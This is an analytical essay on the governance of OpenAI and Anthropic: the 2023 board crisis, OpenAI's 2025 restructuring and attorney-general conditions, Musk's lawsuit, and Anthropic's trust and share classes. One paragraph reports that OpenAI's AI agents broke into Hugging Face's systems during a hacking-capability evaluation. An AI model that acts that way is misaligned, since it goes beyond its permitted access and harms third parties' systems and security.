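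What they got didn't last long. In March 2024, after the investigators reported, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Microsoft, which had tried to get a seat during the negotiations, became a non-voting observer. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (The Mendocino Voice).

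### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal (such as a board) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (such as management) can recommend one. Each tries to find out what the possible projects are worth, and each may fail. If the principal learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent does, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly would probably be worse and his favourite project is usually at least somewhat good for her too. The agent then has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

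Suppose, using invented numbers, that the board has a 20% chance of being well informed about a decision and management has a 90% chance. The board then decides 20% of the time. Management effectively decides in 90% of the remaining cases, or 72% of the total, and in the last 8% neither knows enough to act. If the board has less time or gets worse information, management decides more often, even though the board's legal rights haven't changed.

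This describes OpenAI before 17 November quite well, since the outside directors depended on Altman for information, but it doesn't describe what happened afterwards. The board overruled its agent, which would have settled the matter in the basic model. Aghion and Tirole leave out the possibility that the agent quits, because they assume that the principal's choice never leaves the agent worse off, on average, than having no project. They mention that quitting becomes relevant in a variant where the principal's choice can leave the agent much worse off.

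Aghion and Tirole quote an idea from the economist Herbert Simon that helps explain how OpenAI's staff behaved. Simon wrote in 1951 that workers accept a boss's authority only if the boss's decisions fall within an "area of acceptance". The directors had the right to remove Altman, but nearly everyone whose cooperation they needed put that decision outside the area. Real authority in the broader sense, the ability to make a decision hold, therefore depends on what other people can do instead of complying, and Microsoft's offer to hire them immediately improved the staff's alternatives.

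### What the letter says about staff opinion

A hypothetical employee has OpenAI shares that would sell for $1 million in the planned sale if Altman returned, but only $200,000 if he stayed away. Microsoft has offered her a job at the same salary. If her signature, one of hundreds, raises the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, signing is worth $800 to her on average (0.1% of $800,000). That isn't much, but she risks almost nothing by signing, because she has a job either way and hundreds of her colleagues are making the same threat.

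She gains financially by signing, so only very strong views on safety could stop her. Her choice changes the board's chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she should refuse only if she would give up more than $800,000 of her own money to see the board win. Few people feel that strongly about a corporate dispute, especially when the board hasn't told them what it is about.

The real stakes were comparable for some employees. *Amoral Drift* reports that the share sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Employees had few opportunities to sell before then.

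Employees may have signed for reasons other than money. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, and many employees probably liked Altman, feared for their life's work or thought the board had behaved badly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's main safety team with Sutskever, also said publicly that the board should resign. The signatures don't show which of these motives employees had, or whether they signed under social pressure. The list was public, with the company's senior executives at the top, and Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

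The letter is good evidence that the staff were willing to quit rather than work for the existing board, but weak evidence that 97% of them trusted Altman or were satisfied with how OpenAI handled safety. Murati's name was first on the list and Sutskever signed too, although the case against Altman had come largely from them, so signing didn't necessarily mean that an employee believed Altman was honest.

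### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is the main statement of the view that no board in this position could have won. It takes its title from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in which a company with a social mission tends to lose it once its shares are widely held. A bidder offers a high price because he plans to drop the mission and make more money. Each small shareholder knows that her vote won't decide the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells, even if she wants the company to keep its mission. Directors expect this and drop the mission themselves to avoid a takeover.

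OpenAI was built to resist that kind of pressure, but *Amoral Drift* argues that its structure protected it from the wrong people. OpenAI had given stakes in its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft, who also supplied the labour and compute it couldn't do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell, sue or vote, but these "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can bring the company to a halt. The illustrative employee above is much like the small shareholder in Hart and Zingales's theory, because her signature alone decides nothing, so she has little reason to weigh the mission heavily.

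Two other accounts by legal scholars also attribute the problem to the structure. In lecture slides on company law, Gadinis (2026) dates the "parallel power centers" at OpenAI to 2019, when it first took investors' money. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) find a "potentially unmanageable tension" in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise billions from investors who want profits and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up.

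If the staff's shares were the problem, one remedy is to pay staff differently. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees shares only if the company meets safety goals, but points out that safety is hard to measure and that such awards usually run for three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. Paying in cash would avoid the conflict, but start-ups rarely have enough.

The chapter's explanation fits the facts, but its evidence is thin. It says that it "can only speculate" about what happened inside OpenAI, and it relies on the staff's incentives rather than anything they said about their reasons. It also says the directors may simply have misjudged how much power the staff and Microsoft had.

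The other reading is that the removal could have succeeded if the directors had handled it better. Zvi, who is generally sympathetic to their concerns about AI, called it "insufficiently considered and planned and massively botched". He argued that if they had good reasons, they needed to share them. ABC7 News reported that Altman has also criticised how they handled it, though he would presumably have objected to a well-run removal too. The directors hadn't secured a chief executive who supported the decision or made any arrangement with Microsoft. They gave the staff no evidence while Altman and his allies were talking to everyone. They also seem not to have foreseen a revolt, since even Sutskever had expected the staff to be fairly indifferent.

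The former directors have a partial answer. *Amoral Drift* quotes one of them as saying that the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", so Toner's remark about destruction shouldn't be taken as the board's plan. Preparing by warning Microsoft or sounding out employees could easily have tipped off Altman, who Sutskever feared would stop the discussions. On this view, the directors could not have prepared properly and still acted.

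That is a reasonable defence of the secrecy before Friday's vote. It doesn't explain the silence afterwards, when Altman already knew and the directors had three days before the letter appeared. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect Murati and other sources, but by Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back.

Better preparation by the directors would probably have helped, because the employees' threat to leave depended on nearly everyone joining. With a willing successor and a published account of their reasons, the directors might have kept enough researchers to hold out, or at least to negotiate a better settlement. It still seems more likely than not that they would have lost. Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive, and the directors would have been asking employees to risk a very large payout over accusations that most of them had only just read.

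## OpenAI's restructuring and who can enforce its mission

OpenAI's nonprofit kept full legal control of the business after Altman's return. In December 2024 the company proposed to end that control. Ten months of objections and negotiation led to a compromise in which the nonprofit still chooses the directors but investors' profits are no longer capped. The directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, but very few people could sue them for failing to do so.

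### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the December 2024 plan, the capped-profit subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have given up its control in exchange for a large block of those shares, and would have funded charitable work in fields such as health care and education. It would no longer have overseen the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

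OpenAI needed more money than it could easily raise under its old structure. Capped profits were unfamiliar and seemed to make investors nervous, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of a $40 billion investment in 2025 conditional on such a change. OpenAI's lawyers later told a jury that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

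In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their main argument came from charity law. A charity can normally sell what it owns for a fair price because it can spend the money on its purpose. A charity that sells a hospital, for example, can pay for patients' treatment elsewhere. But OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, and control of a company that may build AGI serves that purpose directly. It is hard to think of anything the nonprofit could buy with the proceeds that would serve it as well.

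The argument is weaker if the nonprofit's control was mostly nominal, which is one way to read the events of November 2023. On that reading, the nonprofit would have exchanged a power it couldn't use for a great deal of money. But its legal rights did help it that weekend. The directors won an investigation and kept one of their seats because nobody could force them out, and a nonprofit without those rights would have had nothing to bargain with.

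A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, dropping the part of its restructuring plan that critics disliked most. It replied to the petition on 15 May, writing in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

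The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by its own attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI also mentioned its talks with the two offices when it announced the change, so the account doesn't rest only on officials who have reason to claim credit. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan, and had hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances.

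### What the Foundation gave up and what it got

OpenAI's exchange of old stakes for new shares, which it calls a recapitalisation, closed on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation got 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft got roughly 27%, leaving about 47% for employees and other investors.

The Foundation lost its claim on profits above the cap. If an early investor's $10 million stake had eventually earned $5 billion, the old limit of 100 times the investment would have left the investor with $1 billion and the nonprofit with $4 billion. Now the investor keeps all $5 billion. In return, the Foundation has a much larger stake in OpenAI's ordinary success than the roughly 2% that the nonprofit reportedly held before. The Foundation gains from this exchange if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but loses if AGI produces the enormous profits that the cap was meant for. Part of that loss is offset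 by a warrant, which gives the Foundation a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain concedes that the stake lets the nonprofit start spending money sooner.

Journalists still use the 26% figure for the Foundation's stake, but it dates from the closing. OpenAI has since sold shares to new investors, including in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors got 14.3% of the company, diluting the Foundation's stake to about 22.3%. That stake would have been worth $190 billion, which is consistent with Not For Private Gain's September figure of "close to $200 billion".

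In November 2026 OpenAI reportedly raised another $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the amount raised as $11 billion. With either amount, the Foundation would now own about 22% of OpenAI, worth some $275 billion. This estimate is rough because it ignores any shares that OpenAI has issued to employees or used to buy other companies.

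The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock called Class N, so dilution doesn't affect it. But dilution reduces the share of the company's gains that goes to charity, and it leaves the Foundation in control of a company in which others have a growing financial stake.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI has arrived, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI can therefore get compute elsewhere more easily than in 2023, though it is hardly independent of Microsoft.

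### The conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement with the nonprofit, sets out the state's conditions. Jennings announced very similar commitments the next day, when she formally stated that she did not object to the deal.

As long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and can also remove them. Two-thirds of the shareholders can remove some directors too. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, including a sale of the company and any change to its stated mission.

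The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. That would presumably count as a change of control, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to one. He cannot veto the change, so he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop it. But the 21 days start only when OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

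The most important condition is that on safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors give profit any reasonable weight.

The condition has two weaknesses. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security. The directors can also pursue a commercial aim without breaking the condition if they sincerely believe it serves the mission. For example, they might argue that OpenAI must release a model quickly to pay for the next one, because a lab that falls behind can't influence how AGI turns out.

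Employees also make many safety decisions that never reach a director. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The incident is good evidence of poor supervision, but it shows little about what the directors considered or whether anyone had asked them.

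Several other conditions require OpenAI to share information. OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, whereas Delaware law would require only a private report to shareholders every two years. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The first public report was due by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in that report, among other things, whether the company still stands by its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.

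Not For Private Gain concluded in November 2025 that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the first proposal. That seems about right. The nonprofit gave up the cap but kept its most important legal powers, which it would have lost under the original plan.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation can enforce the mission without a court by dismissing OpenAI Group's directors, but its directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. For most of the first year after the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is the only executive among the directors.

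Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. He may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer and must receive the same information as its directors. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties to each, and OpenAI Group's compliance chief helps provide that training.

OpenAI added two directors to both boards in July 2026: David Vélez, who founded the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Not For Private Gain objects that both banks are OpenAI customers prominent enough to be featured on its website. This is a milder conflict than a large shareholding would be, since customers don't gain when OpenAI charges more, but they may well want new models quickly. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of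 OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets the board itself decide whether a director's outside interests matter.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board. He attends OpenAI Group's board only as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker reports. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition about a month early. It adds expertise in AI safety, but most of the Foundation's directors still sit on both boards.

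Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants. But she worries about the overlap between the boards. For directors who also oversee the business, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI governs itself, because the law doesn't require it to publish much.

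Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. That goes too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, though it couldn't make the decision hold. Kolter has since testified that his committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the delays were or what they were for, so the committee may have won only the easy cases.

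The Foundation may also lack the staff for hard cases. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that it employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the business, and it had not yet appointed a chief executive. The campaigners also criticise Taylor for testifying that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, so I would be wary of treating the remark as an admission. But the Foundation is supposed to check the corporation's safety decisions, and it needs some people who can do that.

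### What an attorney general can do

The public can't sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission, because the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to its beneficiaries, and OpenAI's memorandum with California gives rights only to the state and the company. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice notes. California's attorney general has similar responsibility for charitable assets in that state and can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

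Bonta also kept his other legal rights. He agreed not to object to the recapitalisation on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI had misled him, he could presumably challenge the deal itself.

The attorneys general have achieved more than anyone else. They got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control without suing it, which no shareholder or donor has come close to doing. They had leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to finish the restructuring, which investors were waiting for. Now that the deal has closed, an attorney general who objects to OpenAI's conduct has to find evidence of a breach and may have to spend years in court.

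California's attorney general may also have reasons not to enforce OpenAI's mission. His memorandum with the company opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first numbered promise is to keep its headquarters in California. State officials normally want these things, but they have little to do with whether AGI benefits all of humanity, and they give the state something to lose in a fight with OpenAI. Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware, so the next one may care less about AI safety. The two sides can also end the memorandum at any time by agreeing in writing.

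### Musk v. OpenAI

A donor might have a claim if a charity has misused a gift. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and sued in 2024 over its turn towards profit. His two claims about the mission that reached trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that OpenAI had held his money for a public purpose and betrayed that purpose, and that the defendants had made gains they should in fairness give back. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the trust.

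The Decoder reports that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI demanded up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains" and the removal of Altman and Brockman. Goldman (2026), whose title gives a higher figure, adds in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that he wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. They also argued that he had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided that he controlled it. That argument weakens his credibility as a defender of the nonprofit, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its promises.

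On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had the final say because the claims were equitable, and American courts traditionally leave such claims to judges. She adopted the verdict the same day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

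Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that jurors first had to decide, for each claim, whether Musk had missed the deadline. If he had, they were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form. They found that he had, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, whether anybody had enriched themselves unjustly or whether Microsoft had helped. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI's change of form was justified.

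Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they did it, which was the question he lost on.

Musk announced in May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But other parts of the lawsuit are still before Gonzalez Rogers, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. On 19 May, Musk asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's account, which runs to at least 10 August, she hadn't ruled on the request and he hadn't filed a notice of appeal.

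If Musk appeals, the jury's unanimity may matter little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own conclusion that Musk sued too late. Even if they disagreed with her, he would still have to prove the rest of his case.

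The claims left in the trial court are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing other AI companies. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. On 1 July Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. MLex (2026) reports that the talks cover every claim that has no final judgment yet, so a settlement could also end the dispute over the charitable trust before any court decides it.

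Musk's case is discouraging for other donors. OpenAI moved towards profit in stages, from the capped-profit subsidiary of 2019 to the recapitalisation of 2025. A donor who sues early has little to show a court, but may be too late after waiting for the change to become obvious. Musk missed the deadline even though he had an insider's knowledge of OpenAI's early years and could afford any lawyer he wanted.

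### Shareholders, before and after a listing

Shareholders can sue OpenAI Group's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. A 2% stake was worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation and is worth $25 billion at November's. The Foundation and Microsoft both hold far more than 2%, but the Foundation would have no need to sue directors it can dismiss, and Microsoft would have to pay for a lawsuit against its own financial interest.

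If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million worth, or about 0.00016% of the company at its latest valuation. One rich individual or a few hundred small shareholders acting together could reach that.

OpenAI seems in no hurry to go public. On 8 June 2026, it announced its confidential filing for an initial public offering only because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It then delayed its plans. In November, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

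A shareholder who met the threshold would face other obstacles. Anyone suing on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the events happened, so someone who first bought shares in 2027 normally couldn't sue over the Hugging Face break-in. Under the Delaware Code, a director who has no conflict of interest doesn't breach the duty of loyalty merely by getting the balance wrong, unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore protect such directors from paying damages. The shareholder might still get a court order, but would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision.

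The threshold may not apply to safety decisions. It covers suits to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but on safety, OpenAI Group's directors are supposed to consider only the mission. A small shareholder could argue that breaking this mission-only rule is an ordinary breach of the charter, which anyone with a single share can sue over, though a court might well disagree.

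A listing would also make it easier for investors who think OpenAI gives up too much profit to sue. Shareholders' financial interests are part of the balance, so the 2% rule currently prevents these investors from suing too. They seem more likely to sue than the mission's defenders because they could gain money. If they challenged a safety decision, the directors could answer that they weren't allowed to consider profit. That would give the directors a strong reason to define safety broadly, which may do more for the mission than any lawsuit brought on its behalf.

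## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, with no nonprofit parent like OpenAI's. It relies on two special shares to stop investors from choosing its directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, holds one. The founders hold the other, which Anthropic added in 2026 while preparing to list on the stock market. Outside investors therefore have very little say, but the two groups that now control Anthropic may disagree.

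### Why the founders chose a different design

Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in February 2021. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), he and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety. Sutskever's account of Amodei's demands suggests that the quarrel was probably also about who should run OpenAI.

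OpenAI began as a charity and had to add a business when donations could no longer cover the cost of compute. Anthropic's founders started two years later, when that cost was already known, and chose a public benefit corporation. Its directors could legally give up profit for safety, but shareholders would normally elect them and might soon replace a board that gave up too much.

The trust addresses that problem by letting people with no financial stake elect most of the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, attributes the idea to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic gave the trust power over some of the board seats, a share that was to grow into a majority, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. OpenAI's founders, by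 contrast, had given their nonprofit control of the whole board.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, and its main power is to elect and remove directors. The trustees don't run the company and can't give its staff orders. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they must use their powers to make the company combine its pursuit of profit with its mission, so they aren't free to pursue safety without regard to profit.

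Anthropic, including its founders, chose the first five trustees in 2023, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence has presumably weakened as trustees have left, although people they helped choose then chose the replacements.

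The trust was slow to fill its seats. Two of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, left within a year. The trust then had only three members for more than a year, until a new trustee joined in June 2025. It was also slow to choose directors. It chose its first, Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later.

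Four of the trust's five seats were filled in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October.

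The trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Zvi concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano, who would have been the obvious exception, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The trustees may not need to be specialists to choose good directors, but they do need to recognise when directors have misjudged a technical danger. For that they would have to rely on advice, much of it probably from Anthropic's own staff.

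### Five classes of share

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes five classes of common stock, and an investor can buy only one of them on the stock exchange.

**Class A** is the ordinary share, with one vote and a claim on profits. Together, Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, however many exist. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

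**Class N** has the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. It belongs mainly to business partners, including Amazon and Google, and converts to Class A when they sell it to someone unconnected with them. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million of these nonvoting shares, or roughly 5% of the company.

The trust holds a single share, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no vote on most other matters and never expires.

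**Class F** is the founders' single share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust doesn't pick. The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

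**Class E** goes to employees other than the founders. It has no claim on profits and votes only on a few special matters. Zvi reports that Anthropic allots it almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity.

The founders' share, Class F, was a late addition. Anthropic published seven drafts of its prospectus, and The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a newsletter by a lawyer who works on such offerings, reports that the first draft had no Class F share. In that draft, the trust had control.

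Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one share class. Founders usually hold shares with extra votes and lose power as they sell them. But Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes however much equity they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they could give even more to charity without losing control.

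That pledge makes the founders less likely to use their votes to enrich themselves, but they still have a lot of money at stake. Dario Amodei had about 237 million shares after the listing, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83. Keeping a fifth of that would leave him with almost $4 billion.

### Counting the votes

If the trustees, who have no shares in Anthropic, decide by simple majority, three of them can choose four of the company's seven directors. Those four would be a majority of the board and could dismiss the chief executive.

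Zvi cautions that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trust could freely fill only three seats, it would not control the board.

Each member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it. Those four can elect the other three directors even if every other shareholder objects. Financial Express puts each founder's personal shares at 1.6% of the total voting power after the listing, or 11.2% for all seven. Together with the Class F share, this gives the founders 61.3% of the general vote if they all agree.

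Ordinary shareholders have real power only when the founders are divided. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a candidate whom 60% of Class A votes support. That candidate then also gets 60% of the Class F vote, so the ordinary shareholders decide the election.

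| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Appoint four of the seven directors | The trust: three trustees, if a simple majority decides |
| Appoint the other three directors | Founder LLC: any four of its seven members |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board; the trust's four directors are enough |
| Sell the company | The board, then normally holders of most of the general vote, which means the founders |
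| Change or abolish the trust | Several parties; according to Zvi, founders and employees together can overrule it |

The trust's directors and the founders can each block a sale the other wants, so a hostile bidder would have to win over both. The July 2026 court ruling on public benefit corporations makes it easier for the directors to reject a high offer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors.

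### Who can overrule the trust

Since 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders has been able to change the trust without the trustees' consent, which is a possible weakness. Anthropic explained at the time that the design was new and might contain mistakes that would need correcting. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power.

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that graded AI companies on safety, objected that this might leave the trust with no power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. His complaint was fair, because a handful of large investors might be able to form the required supermajority, and nobody outside the company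 could tell whether they could.

Fried and Reiter see the same provision as an advantage. According to Fortune (2026), they consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because its investors had a way out, at least before the listing. They worry that guardians whom nobody can dismiss will cost investors a fortune, while Stein-Perlman's concern is that guardians will never dare to make a decision that loses investors money. A supermajority rule can't fully satisfy both concerns, because any threshold low enough for investors to remove bad trustees will also let them threaten good ones.

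The Class F share seems to have made investors less of a threat to the trust. They hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they can't reach a simple majority against the founders. The more serious threat now comes from inside Anthropic. One of Zvi's main conclusions from the prospectus is that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably do this through their Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters, and the trust's powers would be an obvious one.

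Frazier and Stokel-Walker give a milder impression. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because they need substantial agreement from several parties. The two accounts are compatible, since the founders can't abolish the trust by themselves, but if Zvi is right, the trust can resist them only while enough employees support it. That would make it a much better safeguard against investors than against the founders.

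Anthropic defends the founders' power mainly by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but the trust would hardly be necessary if everyone could rely on that. The company's argument for allowing changes at all is better. KSL quotes its aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and a company that expects its technology to transform the world can't sensibly make its governance permanent.

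*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the harsher critique that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The listing partly addresses this, because the share classes are now public and investors have fewer votes. Still, the trust has little record of using its power. It has chosen directors, but it is not publicly known to have removed one or opposed the founders on anything important.

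### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no fixed end date. It starts to lapse only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a 450-day transition follows, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The whole process takes about a year and a half.

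Until then, fewer and fewer people could hold the same votes. If only three founders remained, any two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote. That might be decades away, but the rule allows it, even though Anthropic presents the rule as shared control by seven people.

Afterwards the trust would have the most power in the company. It would still elect most of the board, and ordinary shareholders would elect the rest. KSL reports that the board would be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so shareholders who wanted new directors might have to wait through several annual elections. Employees would lose their Class E votes when the founders lost theirs. If these are the two groups that can together overrule the trust, they would lose that power.

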